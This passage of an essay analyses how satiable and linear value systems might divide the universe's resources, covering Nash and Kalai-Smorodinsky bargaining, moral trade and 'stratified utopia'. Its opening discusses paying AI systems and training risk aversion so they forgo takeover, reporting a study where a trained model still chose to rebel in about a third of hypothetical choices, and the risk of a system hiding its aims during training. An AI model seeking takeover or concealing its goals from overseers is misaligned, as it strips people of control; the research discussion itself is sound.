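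That last condition is the hardest to meet. Developers can offer real gambles for small sums, but they can't safely let a system practise deciding whether to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor, Maltbie and colleagues (2026) tested how far caution learned on small gambles carries over to much larger ones. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it written choices with astronomically large prizes. Before training, it chose the safe option, which stood for cooperation, about 2 per cent of the time. After training on examples of cautious answers, it did so about 70 per cent of the time, but it still chose to rebel in almost a third of cases. These were also hypothetical choices by a small model, so they are weak evidence of how a capable system would act if it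 had a real opportunity to take over and a reason to hide its aims during training.

Larger models already have some aversion to risk, but far too little to make them accept a small guaranteed share. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the discount for risk grew from about 5 per cent of a gamble's expected value to about 15 per cent. If a system applied the same 15 per cent discount to a coin toss for the whole universe, it would give up the toss only for a guaranteed share of at least 42.5 per cent.

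Even if the training worked, caution could be harmful in a system with the wrong aims. Thornley and MacAskill warn that a risk-averse system whose only aim was human welfare might refuse to take a very beneficial action that carried a tiny risk of a hellish future. It might even try to end humanity to rule that future out. They therefore advise against making a system risk-averse if it maximises welfare without constraints. They see less danger if it follows instructions within fixed limits. A critic might add that an AI system working for pay does good work only as far as its employers can recognise it. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying some payments until people can judge the work properly, but the system would then have to trust them for longer.

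Outsiders could also try to buy a satiable system's help. The flat curve helps here because once an offer passes a few hundred dollars, the system cares almost entirely about how likely it is to be paid. It would choose a developer who promised $394 over a slightly less trustworthy outsider who promised the whole universe. The scheme is worth testing as a failsafe, but the evidence so far doesn't justify relying on it.

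### If humans get the sliver

AI systems could also end up with nearly everything, leaving humans a tiny share. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that this would be a grave loss even if nobody's quality of life suffered. Individual humans could never grow into minds as powerful as the strongest AI systems, because a given amount of matter can support only so much computation. After the stars burn out, a civilisation with a small stock of usable resources would also have to shrink or stop sooner than one with a larger stock.

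The reply is that a sliver would be enough to meet most human wants. An average galaxy has around 500 billion stars, or about 60 for each person now alive. A galaxy would give someone with the saturating curve 99 per cent of the value they could get from the whole universe. Someone content with the common-sense utopia described earlier would need only the Solar System. People who call a sliver wonderful are usually comparing it with life today or with extinction, and by either comparison they are right, but Nesov is comparing it with everything humanity could have had.

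*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* does not settle how quickly extra resources would stop mattering to people who could live as long as their resources lasted. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, an online essay about a scenario where people's wealth before advanced AI shapes their permanent claims in space, argues that extra resources might never stop mattering. A person soon has enough living space, but more usable energy allows a longer life. Someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one, so the essay treats unequal shares as unequal lifespans.

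That is a serious reply to the idea that only unusual moral theories are linear. But a thousand times as many years need not be a thousand times as valuable. Suppose someone could either have a trillion years of good life for certain or toss a coin for 2.1 trillion years or immediate death. If value is linear in years, they should take the toss. I doubt many people would, though nobody has reliable intuitions about a trillion years. Some people may also want the option to keep growing, which a small fixed share would remove however pleasant it was.

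For anyone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible, there is no such uncertainty, and accepting a tiny share means losing nearly everything. This is why Nesov favours a lasting pause on creating rival AI systems. Humanity could wait 1,000 years and lose only about one part in 5 million of the accessible galaxies. But people alive now could lose their chance of a greatly extended life, so someone who cared mainly about them might prefer a tiny share soon to a much larger one later.

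A small share is also valuable only if humans can keep it. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* thinks the outcome is fragile because it requires AI systems to care enough about humans to spare them but too little to share power. If they cared slightly less, humans might die out. Another commenter points out that a billionaire could give a stranger a few dollars at almost no cost, and usually doesn't. Nesov replies that humanity as a whole would be far more noticeable than one stranger, and preserving it would take few resources. The AI systems would still have to care about us a little.

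Someone with satiable values gains far more from security than from extra territory. Under the saturating curve, if such a person has a 90 per cent chance of keeping one galaxy, raising that chance to 95 per cent adds about 5 percentage points to their expected value fraction. Replacing the galaxy with the entire universe, while leaving the chance at 90 per cent, adds about 0.6 percentage points.

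## What division would bargaining produce?

Two factions that both prefer a deal to a fight still have to agree on which deal. For example, two square-root factions with even odds of winning would both accept any division that gives each at least a quarter of the stock. Bargaining theory has rules for picking one of these possible divisions. The rules are based on how much each side would gain relative to the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal.

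The best-known rule is the Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It picks the division with the largest product of gains,

(V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the values that the two factions place on the division, and d₁ and d₂ are the values they place on having no deal. The main alternative, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, starts from the most that each side could gain from any deal the other would accept. It gives both sides the same fraction of that best possible gain, and makes the fraction as large as the stock allows.

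Both rules choose a division that can't be improved for one faction without making the other worse off. Both treat factions in identical positions identically. Neither requires the factions to share a unit of value, so multiplying all of one faction's values by a thousand doesn't change the division.

### A linear faction and four possible partners

Suppose neither faction gets anything without a deal, and one of them has linear value. If its partner gets a share y, which the partner values at V(y), the Nash solution maximises (1 − y) × V(y), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets 1 − y equal to V(y)/V(1). The table shows the results for four kinds of partner.

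| Partner's value | Partner's share (Nash) | Value fractions, linear / partner (Nash) | Partner's share (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | Value fraction of each (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Square root | 33.3% | 66.7% / 57.7% | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| Logarithm, ln(1 + 10⁶y) | 8.1% | 91.9% / 81.8% | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| Straight line up to 1% of the stock, then flat | 1% | 99% / 100% | 0.99% | 99.01% |

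In the last row, the partner's value stops rising at a share k, here 1 per cent. As long as k is no more than half, the Nash solution gives the partner exactly k, because up to that point a little more territory raises the partner's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the linear faction's, and beyond it the partner gains nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the partner slightly less, k/(1 + k), because it requires both sides to get the same fraction of their maximum gain. At a share of k, the partner would get all of its maximum and the linear faction only 99 per cent.

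The Nash rule gives the logarithmic partner about 8.1 per cent of the stock, the share y at which (1 − y)/y very nearly equals ln(10⁶y). Giving the partner another tenth of a percentage point of the stock would raise its gain by about 0.11 per cent and lower the linear faction's by the same proportion. An equal split would give the partner 95 per cent of what it wants and the linear faction 50 per cent. Under the Nash division, the partner gets 13 percentage points less than under an equal split, and the linear faction gets 42 more.

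The logarithm here has a unit of one millionth of the stock, or about 20,000 galaxies. If the unit is one star system instead, the partner's share falls to 2.1 per cent under Nash, which gives it 92 per cent of what it wants, and to 5.7 per cent under Kalai-Smorodinsky, which gives it 94 per cent.

If the factions get nothing without an agreement, a faction with concave value never gets more than half the stock from a linear one under either rule. It still does better by its own standards than a second linear faction would. But it has a reason to lie, because a logarithmic faction that passed itself off as linear would get half the stock and 95 per cent of its possible value, instead of the 82 per cent it would get by being honest under the Nash rule. The rules therefore need some way of checking what each faction wants, which may be easier to do with an AI system that others can inspect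 than with a government.

### The axiom that separates the two rules

The basic difference between the rules is whether options that nobody chooses should affect the result. Nash thought they shouldn't. Under his condition, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a division that is the solution should remain the solution when some of the other possible divisions are removed.

Suppose a treaty bars the logarithmic faction from ever holding more than 20 per cent of the stock. Under Nash its share stays at 8.1 per cent, because that division is still available. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky its share falls from 14.2 to 7.8 per cent, although 14.2 per cent would still be legal. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives every faction the same fraction of its best possible gain, and the treaty has lowered the logarithmic faction's best possible gain, so a smaller share now gives it that fraction.

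In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) report the standard complaint against Nash's axiom, that lowering the most a bargainer could achieve may reasonably lower what it aspires to. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution replaces the axiom with monotonicity. Roughly, if new options let one side do better at every level of satisfaction the other might reach, and the other's best possible outcome hasn't changed, the first side must not end up worse off.

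I don't think either axiom is obviously right for dividing galaxies, but Nash's has a practical advantage. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, factions would have a reason to argue about limits on holdings that none of them expected to reach.

### What happens without a deal

So far, failing to reach a deal has meant that every faction gets nothing. That might be accurate if any faction could stop all the others from launching probes, but other outcomes are more likely. The next table applies the Nash solution from several disagreement points to the same linear and logarithmic factions, with a unit of one millionth of the stock. If the factions fight, none of the stock is wasted and the loser gets nothing.

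| If there is no deal | Logarithmic faction's share | Its value fraction | Linear faction's value fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 8.1% | 82% | 92% |
| A fight it has a 10% chance of winning | 1.1% | 67% | 99% |
| A fight it has a 50% chance of winning | 9.1% | 83% | 91% |
| A fight it has a 90% chance of winning | 52% | 95% | 48% |
| Each faction keeps the half it owns | 50% | 95% | 50% |

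Factions with concave value do far better when bargaining starts from equal property rights than when it starts from equal military power. An even fight is a bad prospect for the logarithmic faction, so it accepts 9 per cent to avoid one. If it already has secure ownership of half the galaxies, it keeps that half, because it still slightly prefers more territory to less and the linear faction has only territory to offer in return.

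Much of the bargaining might therefore be about the disagreement point. Factions could try to improve it by arming themselves, claiming territory early or threatening to do damage if talks fail. Treutlein (2023) notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that the Nash solution can leave someone worse off than if everyone had pursued their own aims, when the sides choose their disagreement actions to strengthen their positions.

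### Paying a faction that has enough

Equal ownership causes a different problem if one faction is completely satiated. Suppose it owns 50 per cent of the stock but gets all the value it can from 1 per cent. It would lose nothing by giving the other 49 per cent to the linear faction, which wants it. But the linear faction can't offer galaxies in exchange, because the satiated faction has no use for more of them.

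The bargaining rules don't select a division. The satiated faction gains nothing under any division, so the product of gains is always zero and every division ties under the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses each faction's gain as a fraction of its best possible gain, which is undefined for the satiated faction because its best possible gain is also zero. The satiated faction is indifferent to its surplus, so it might keep it or give it away.

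The surplus has a definite exchange value only if the satiated faction wants something else. Protection for the territory it keeps is an obvious candidate. The faction might also want control of particular places, or a promise about how the linear faction treats animals or digital minds.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, describes what happens when both sides value such a good linearly. Suppose the linear faction would trade up to 100 units of it for the surplus, and the satiated faction would give up the surplus for nothing. The deal then creates 100 units of benefit. If the linear faction has enough of the good, it trades 50 units for the surplus under both bargaining rules.

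*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives a starker example, in which Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a penny, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can divide only the tokens, both rules give them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can also pay Alice money, the essay recommends that he take every token and pay her $500 million. One reader objects that this puts no value on Bob's better exchange rate. The reply is that they get the billion dollars only if both agree, so both are equally necessary, although Bob should first recover anything he spent to get the better rate.

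That argument is weaker with many factions. If a hundred satiated factions had surplus galaxies and only one linear faction wanted them, the linear faction could buy from whichever seller asked the least, and competition would push the price towards zero. With one seller and many linear buyers, the price would rise towards the most any buyer would pay.

### Markets and the product of utilities

A market can sometimes reach the Nash solution without anyone calculating it. Suppose a mediator gives each faction the same amount of artificial money, which is worthless outside the market, and finds prices at which the factions together want to buy exactly what is available. If the factions' values are linear, the resulting division maximises the product of their utilities. This follows from a classic theorem by Gale, Eisenberg and others, which *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia,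 Moulin and colleagues, 2017) describes.

Suppose there are two kinds of star systems, those with habitable planets and those without. One faction, the settlers, puts 80 of its 100 points of value on having all the habitable systems and 20 on having all the rest. The other, the builders, puts 60 on the habitable systems and 40 on the rest. Each faction has one unit of money.

The market clears when the habitable systems cost 1.2 units in total and the others cost 0.8. The settlers spend everything on habitable systems and get five-sixths of them, worth 67 points. The builders buy all the other systems and the remaining sixth of the habitable ones, worth 50 points. The product of utilities is 80x × (100 − 60x), where x is the settlers' share of the habitable systems, and it is also largest when x is five-sixths.

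Compared with an equal split of everything, the settlers gain 17 points and the builders gain nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, with a disagreement point of nothing, would give both sides 57 points. If the disagreement point were an equal split, the Nash solution would give the settlers about 58 points and the builders 56. The market gives everyone equal budgets, but it maximises the product of total utilities rather than the product of gains over an equal split.

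The theorem also applies to some nonlinear values, provided each faction's preferences between bundles stay the same when both bundles grow in proportion. It then uses a utility scale on which doubling a bundle doubles its utility, which leaves out any diminishing returns to the bundle as a whole. Suppose a square-root faction and a linear faction divide a single kind of resource. A market with equal budgets gives the square-root faction half, but the Nash solution based on its attitude to gambles gives it a third.

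Equal budgets and equal ownership lead to different results when one faction is satiated. Suppose one faction needs only 1 per cent of the galaxies. If both factions get equal budgets of artificial money, the satiated faction buys its 1 per cent and leaves most of its budget unspent, because the money has no other use. The linear faction buys the other 99 per cent. But if each faction starts with half the galaxies, no price balances supply and demand. At any positive price, the linear faction can afford only as many galaxies as it already owns, so the satiated faction's surplus goes unsold. At a price of zero, the linear faction wants more galaxies than there are.

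With linear values, the market has another advantage. Bogomolnaia and colleagues' results imply that no faction would end up worse off if astronomers found that more galaxies were within reach. But their model assumes that each party cares only about what it receives. Many moral views also apply to what happens in other people's territory, and a market that sells galaxies without conditions on their use would not take this into account.

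### Unequal power and rules that add

Each side's resources affect the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions only through the disagreement point. If an alliance that owns nearly every galaxy makes a deal with a faction that owns one planet, and the deal creates something both value linearly, both rules split that gain equally. This may seem fair because neither side could create the gain alone, or absurd because the alliance is billions of times larger.

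One alternative is to put the factions' values on a common scale and maximise the total. Stuart Armstrong proposed one such rule in 2013, and Treutlein discusses it in an appendix. The rule rescales each faction's values so that the faction's largest possible gain over the disagreement point counts as 1, then selects the division with the largest sum.

This kind of rule can strongly favour a party with diminishing returns. Suppose two factions each own half the stock. One values it linearly. The other already has nearly all it wants, but would gain a little from the next 40 per cent of the stock and nothing from the last 10. Rescaling gives that small gain the same weight as the linear faction's gain from acquiring the other half. The sum of the rescaled values is then largest when the nearly satisfied faction takes the extra 40 per cent, leaving the linear faction with a tenth of the stock.

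The rule also exaggerates small differences in power. If two linear factions own 51 and 49 per cent of the stock, the larger one has slightly less left to gain, so the rescaling gives it slightly more weight per galaxy. Maximising the sum then gives it the whole stock.

The argument for such rules is that they produce larger gains on average, so someone who didn't know which side of a deal they would be on might agree in advance to use one. But factions dividing the universe would probably know who was stronger, and they might make only one such deal. Treutlein rejects rescaled sums because they can make someone worse off than no compromise would. The Nash solution can't do that, because it considers only divisions that are at least as good for everyone as the disagreement point.

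### Early and late bargains

The shape of someone's value curve can depend on how much they already have. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider people who value some goods with steeply diminishing returns and others linearly. If these people bargained today, the first kind of good might give them most of what they want. Once they were very rich, they would already have plenty of those goods and would value additional resources linearly.

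Suppose someone puts 90 of their 100 points of value on a comfortable life, which takes 1 per cent of the stock, and spreads the other 10 evenly over the whole stock. If they bargain with a linear faction under the Nash rule while their comfort is still at stake, they get 1 per cent of the stock and 90.1 points of value, and the linear faction gets 99 per cent.

Now suppose they already have their 1 per cent and will keep it whatever happens. Only their linear desires are left, so the Nash solution splits the remaining 99 per cent equally. They end up with 50.5 per cent of the stock and about 95 points of value. Waiting until then to bargain adds only 5 points to their value but halves the linear faction's share.

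Linear factions therefore have a strong reason to seek a binding agreement while other people are still poor or insecure. People who expect to be rich have a weaker reason to wait, and they may not notice how much territory an early deal gives away. An early deal may not be unfair to them, since they would get nearly all of what they wanted at the time, but their later selves or descendants might consider it unfair.

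Forethought adds that both the distribution of power and what happens if the parties fail to agree can change over time. The example above holds these fixed, except for the secure 1 per cent. In practice, if someone waited for security, the linear faction might use the time to become much stronger.

### Which rule do people prefer?

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer compromises that maximise a product or a sum. Adults in the United States imagined that a local health department was considering three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. Each proposal would improve one measure, such as the cost of a medical visit, the waiting time for an appointment or years of life. Participants chose the proposal they thought was the best compromise.

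In one case, a proposal would save two of the groups $101 each per visit and the third only $1, while another would save each group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum of savings, $203 to $153, but the equal one has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

The experiment had four versions, with 102 participants in each. In three of them, participants saw charts that showed the sums as areas, the products as volumes, or both. The table gives the results for the main set of scenarios.

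| | With charts | Without charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the product's answer when the rules disagreed | 67–76% | 54% |
| Chose the sum's answer when the rules disagreed | 11–18% | 17% |
| Chose the shared answer when the rules agreed | 64–76% | 42% |

Random guessing would produce 33 per cent. Participants clearly preferred the product, even when they saw only the chart designed to favour the sum. Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred the product's answer to that of a sum with a penalty for inequality, and to that of a rule that maximises the outcome of the worst-off group. But without charts, fewer than half chose the proposal that both the sum and the product favoured, so many of them may have found the numbers hard to follow.

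These results are weaker evidence about dividing galaxies than they might seem. The experiment didn't include the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The participants judged a compromise between other people and had nothing of their own at stake. Maximising a product also gives the same answer as maximising a sum of logarithms, so someone who adds up benefits, but values the first $50 of savings more than the second, could make the same choices as someone who believes in Nash bargaining.

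### Bargaining between moral theories

Philosophers have applied the same mathematics to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as bargainers and raise each one's gain to the power of the person's credence in it, meaning how likely the person thinks the theory is to be true. The solution maximises

(V₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (V₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the credences. For factions, the exponents could stand for population or votes instead.

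Under the ordinary Nash solution, factions can gain by splitting up. If one of two linear factions divides into two and each half bargains separately, the halves together get two-thirds of the stock. The exponents remove this incentive because the halves share the original faction's weight, which keeps their combined share at one half. Groups might still want to leave the main deal and make their own, however. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution is sometimes unstable because all members of a subgroup could do better by cooperating only with each other.

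If the disagreement point gives each theory its worst possible outcome, two linear theories divide a budget in proportion to their credences. Concave theories get less than their proportional share of resources, and linear theories that bargain with them get more. Suppose a linear theory with a credence of 10 per cent bargains with the logarithmic theory from the table of partners, which has a credence of 90 per cent. The linear theory gets 59 per cent of the stock, and the logarithmic theory gets 94 per cent of its possible value from the rest. With the credences reversed, the logarithmic theory gets 1.2 per cent of the stock and 68 per cent of its possible value.

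Another approach gives each theory a budget proportional to its credence and lets the theories trade. The linear theory with 10 per cent credence then keeps 10 per cent of the stock, unless it has something other than resources to offer. The logarithmic theory keeps 90 per cent and gets 99 per cent of its possible value. This protects concave theories' resources, but it leaves the linear theory with much less and raises the logarithmic theory's share of its possible value by only about 5 percentage points.

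Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer putting theories on a common scale and maximising expected value across them to bargaining. One of their reasons is that the bargaining solution ranks splitting a budget among linear theories equally with a suitably weighted lottery that gives one theory the whole budget. They doubt that people who want to split a charitable budget would be just as happy with the lottery.

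Their other main reason is that the result depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate money to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one, which disagree about both choices. The choice about money matters more under the utilitarian theory, and the choice about killing matters more under the common-sense theory.

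If Jenny settles the two questions separately, under the Nash solution she should toss a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 on both theories. If she settles them together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both theories. A treaty that divided the universe one galaxy at a time could miss similar bargains, but one that covered everything at once would be much harder to negotiate.

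## How can a satiable view and a linear view both get nearly everything?

Jenny's two theories both did well because she followed each one on the question where its stakes were higher. Two people with different moral views can make the same kind of exchange. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants less animal suffering. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and that Victoria will start giving 1 per cent of her income to the world's poorest people. Paul gives up a small convenience, and the poor get several hundred dollars a year. Victoria gives up a modest sum and roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed their mind about animals or poverty.

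Trade can also work between people who are directly opposed. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity that campaigns for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if they disagree about how effective the campaigners are. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then values the original pair of gifts at a net $500 to their own cause. Both still prefer sending $2,000 to Oxfam if each thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side's charity.

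Deals like these are rare, and Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats, which is a problem of factual trust. Receipts, regular checks and deposits that a cheat would forfeit can help. There is also a problem of counterfactual trust, because Paul might have become a vegetarian anyway, in which case Victoria would gain nothing from the deal. No contract can fix this, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. Moral trade could also reward bad behaviour, if people started eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would pay them to stop. Legal problems can also prevent trades. In 2012 a website called Repledge offered to cancel out matching Republican and Democratic donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before any trades took place, apparently over unresolved questions of election law.

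### The Milky Way and everything else

Ord doubts that moral trade could match the gains from ordinary trade. Forethought is more hopeful about the distant future. In its central example, most people have common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians fill every other accessible galaxy with as much wellbeing as they can. If one galaxy is as useful as another, the utilitarians lose only one 20-billionth of what they could have had. The majority also do very well, since they have a whole galaxy and the utopia they want would fit inside the Solar System.

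Two value systems are resource-compatible if the same stock of resources can satisfy both almost fully. A satiable system and a linear one often are, because a tiny share of the resources is enough for the satiable one, and the rest can go to the linear one.

The utilitarians could be a small minority and still end up with nearly every galaxy. Forethought compares this kind of trade to a multi-millionaire trying to buy every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he might get most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have his money.

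But a satiated majority won't trade its surplus galaxies for more galaxies, so trade also requires the two groups to value different things. Forethought lists four differences that could last even in a technologically mature society.

Groups with satiable and linear views might want different kinds of resources. Some groups might want star systems with rocky planets at a habitable distance, or especially beautiful regions to preserve. A faction that houses digital minds might care only about matter and energy, and would gladly swap one habitable system for two barren ones. Groups might also care about location, as people attached to our own Solar System do.

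Differences in patience could have enormous effects. Suppose someone discounts future goods by only 0.001 per cent a year. Light takes roughly 2.5 million years to reach us from Andromeda. A galaxy this person can't use for that long is worth one 70-billionth as much to them as one they could use today. They would trade it for almost anything that helped people now alive.

The factions could also value risky claims differently, because nobody may be able to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a square-root faction owns only a claim to a billion galaxies, and there is an even chance that aliens hold all of them or none. To this faction, the claim is worth as much as 250 million galaxies for certain. A linear faction would trade up to 500 million galaxies for it.

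Most of this bargaining would probably happen before widespread settlement. As MacAskill notes, the parties would therefore be trading claims to places nobody had reached yet, much as people trade options and futures today.

Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts fully enforceable and to find far more possible trades with very little effort. Enforcement matters because, as Ord points out, most forms of consequentialism imply that it is wrong to keep your side of a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it won't hurt your reputation. Utilitarians who had already received 20 billion galaxies would therefore have a moral reason, on their own view, to take the Milky Way as well.

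Better contracts wouldn't solve the counterfactual problem. If the majority would never have used the distant galaxies, the utilitarians are paying for something they could have had free. A majority that understood this might announce plans for galaxies it had no interest in using. Clear property rights would help, because the utilitarians would then need the owners' consent regardless of what the owners had planned.

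### Near and distant resources

In *Stratified Utopia*, Cleo Nardo (2025) examines the case of location by contrasting mundane values, such as raising children, enjoying weekends and being admired by friends, with exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Most people hold some of both. Mundane values are satiable and concern nearby places, the near future and physical bodies. Exotic values are linear and give equal weight to all times and places.

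A stratified utopia divides space into shells around Earth, with mundane values served near Earth and exotic ones in the distant galaxies. The innermost shell is a world much like ours without factory farming or extreme poverty. People live for centuries in the shells beyond it, redesign their bodies further out, and live in simulations further still. The outermost shell might hold only matter arranged to maximise some idealised value, possibly with no conscious beings.

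Let x be the proportion of near resources that goes to exotic values, and y the proportion of distant resources that does. Nardo supposes that

mundane value = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic value = x + 100y.

| Division | x | y | Mundane value | Exotic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gets half of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Mundane side gets everything | 0 | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| Each side gets what it wants less | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
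| Each side gets what it wants more | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Moving from an equal split to complete separation raises each side from 50.5 to 100, which is 99 per cent of what it would get from controlling everything. Complete separation is also the Nash solution when the equal split is the starting point.

As with the ecologists and the animal welfarists, the gain comes from different priorities, not from diminishing returns. If each side cared only 3 times as much about one pile as about the other, giving each side the pile it preferred would provide 75 per cent of its maximum. If each side cared equally about both piles, dividing them this way would gain nothing. In the real case, a pile as small as one galaxy can be worth 100 points to a view because that view is satiable.

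The same formulas show roughly how well a minority could do. Suppose the exotic side owns only 1 per cent of each pile, so it starts with 1.01 points and the mundane side with 99.99. If it trades its near resources for the rest of the distant ones, each side ends up with 100 points. This is the best trade the minority could hope for, since the mundane side gains only 0.01 points. The Nash solution would instead give the minority about half the distant resources. A minority that starts with less than about 1 per cent could, at best, multiply its share of the distant resources by 101.

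People with mundane values could do just as well if they were the minority. A faction that doesn't care about location would value the Milky Way as one galaxy among 20 billion, so anyone with a secure claim to two distant galaxies should be able to trade them for it. The faction might demand more if it needed the Milky Way as a base for launching probes.

The two sides could divide time instead of space, serving mundane values everywhere for a million years and exotic values afterwards. That would suit anyone who discounts the future heavily. Nardo prefers to divide space, because many people with modest wants still care about their distant descendants and about sacred places, and would hate an arrangement that eventually let someone convert them all into something more efficient.

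### How likely is a stratified utopia?

Nardo puts the chance at about 5 per cent, by multiplying rough probabilities for four premises.

| Premise | What has to be true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Each kind of resource goes to whoever values it most | 75% |
| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values dominate the division, with comparable influence | 50% |
| Resource compatibility | They still want different resources when the division happens | 45% |
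| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% |

Efficient allocation could fail because everyone dies first, or because conflict gives each side the opposite of what it wants. Value composition fails if one side has all the power, which might happen if people build an AI system with aims foreign to humans. Nardo adds that alien civilisations might leave us only 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, perhaps too few to satisfy mundane values. That worry seems misplaced, since even 100,000 average galaxies would provide about 6 million stars for each person now alive.

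Resource compatibility fails if people with ordinary wants start competing for distant galaxies, for example to outrank their neighbours. Nardo doubts that people would seek status this way, because they show off with expensive things rather than massive ones, and land near Earth would cost far more than remote stars. Persistence fails if nobody can enforce old agreements, or if attackers have the advantage over defenders.

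Nardo calls the multiplication naive, and some of the probabilities look too low. The first three premises together have a probability of 17 per cent. If contracts could be iron-clad, the persistence premise might have a probability of 80 per cent, which would make the total 13.5 per cent. The value composition premise is also stricter than it needs to be, because a side with only 1 per cent of the resources can still gain enormously from trade. But all these probabilities are guesses, and small changes to several of them could raise or lower the total a lot.

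### Objections

One commenter on *Stratified Utopia* thinks Nardo began with an attractive future and then looked for reasons to expect it. Nardo lists markets, war, bargaining, an autocrat with mixed values, and an AI system that carries out humanity's idealised wishes as possible routes to that future, but the commenter sees no explanation of how any of them would produce it. Nardo accepts that a better forecast would start from the most likely futures, and gives this one a 5 to 10 per cent chance.

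The objection is strongest for war. Nardo argues that each side would use up its forces defending what it valued most, so fighting would produce the same division as trade. But a side that won outright would have no need to stop, and the commenter expects the winner to take everything. The objection is weaker for markets and bargaining, where both sides can see that they would gain by separating.

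The commenter also thinks the plan would throw away more than 90 per cent of the value in the universe. Whether this is right depends partly on how much is reserved for ordinary human life. If the reserve is one galaxy, a linear faction loses almost nothing. Nardo sometimes describes the split as 99 to 1. A 1 per cent reserve would be 200 million galaxies, far more than satiable people need, and a linear faction would still lose only 1 per cent of the value.

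A loss of 90 per cent would have to come from the distant galaxies, and could easily happen there. A total utilitarian would consider an outermost shell without conscious beings almost entirely wasted. Nardo's category of exotic values includes both the utilitarian and anyone who wants such a shell, and a deal with satiable people does nothing to settle the conflict between them.

Others may feel that the satiable side gets too little. Nardo admits some unease about one side taking 99 per cent of the stars, but replies that a share's worth depends on what its owner wants. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects to a scenario in which some people buy up others' galaxies and a permanent underclass remains, though a rich one by the standards of 2026. Someone who really is satiable loses nothing by selling, but a seller who is wrong about being satiable, or whose children turn out to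 want more, could lose almost everything and have no way to undo the sale.

Extra resources can't resolve disputes over sacred sites. Nardo wants a future in which nobody mourns a loss, but concedes that this may be impossible in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if the Temple were never rebuilt on the Temple Mount, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. Both groups need the same small piece of land, and a replica in another galaxy wouldn't satisfy them. When a direct exchange isn't possible, Ord suggests lotteries or side payments, but many believers would find either offensive.

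Some people would need few resources but care about how others live. The commenter imagines one person who sees wild nature as a hell of suffering, and another who thinks life in an environment run entirely by AI would be torture. Nardo replies that people who are horrified by wild animal suffering usually care about its total amount, so they have far more at stake in distant galaxies than on Earth. Nardo finds it harder to accommodate someone who cares only that there is no suffering on Earth. This person wants just one planet, but other people want to go on living ordinary lives there, pains included. Nardo has no good answer, except that such values seem rare. The commenter points to Brian Tomasik and to people who think nature has intrinsic value, and concludes that somebody will lose out.

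Whether a deal is possible in such cases depends on what the other side would have to give up. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing from a ban on torture in every galaxy, so a satiable faction could probably get one in a trade. But the utilitarian would lose nearly everything if settling those galaxies were banned. And if each side finds the other's utopia abhorrent, putting them in different galaxies may not help.

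Even people who don't object to the distant galaxies might find it harder to care about ordinary life if they knew what was out there. Nardo suggests firewalls that would stop news of the outer shells from reaching the inner ones. When people in the inner shells died, they could move outward if they would endorse this on reflection. A firewall might protect the feel of ordinary life, but it would stop residents from checking whether the other side was keeping its promises.

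### A small guaranteed share

Some satiable factions may have nothing to trade and would depend on the generosity of whoever controls the resources. For such cases, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, propose a standard they call epsilon-magnanimity, after the usual mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. The goal is to satisfy a wide range of satiable values as soon as this takes only a minute fraction of total resources.

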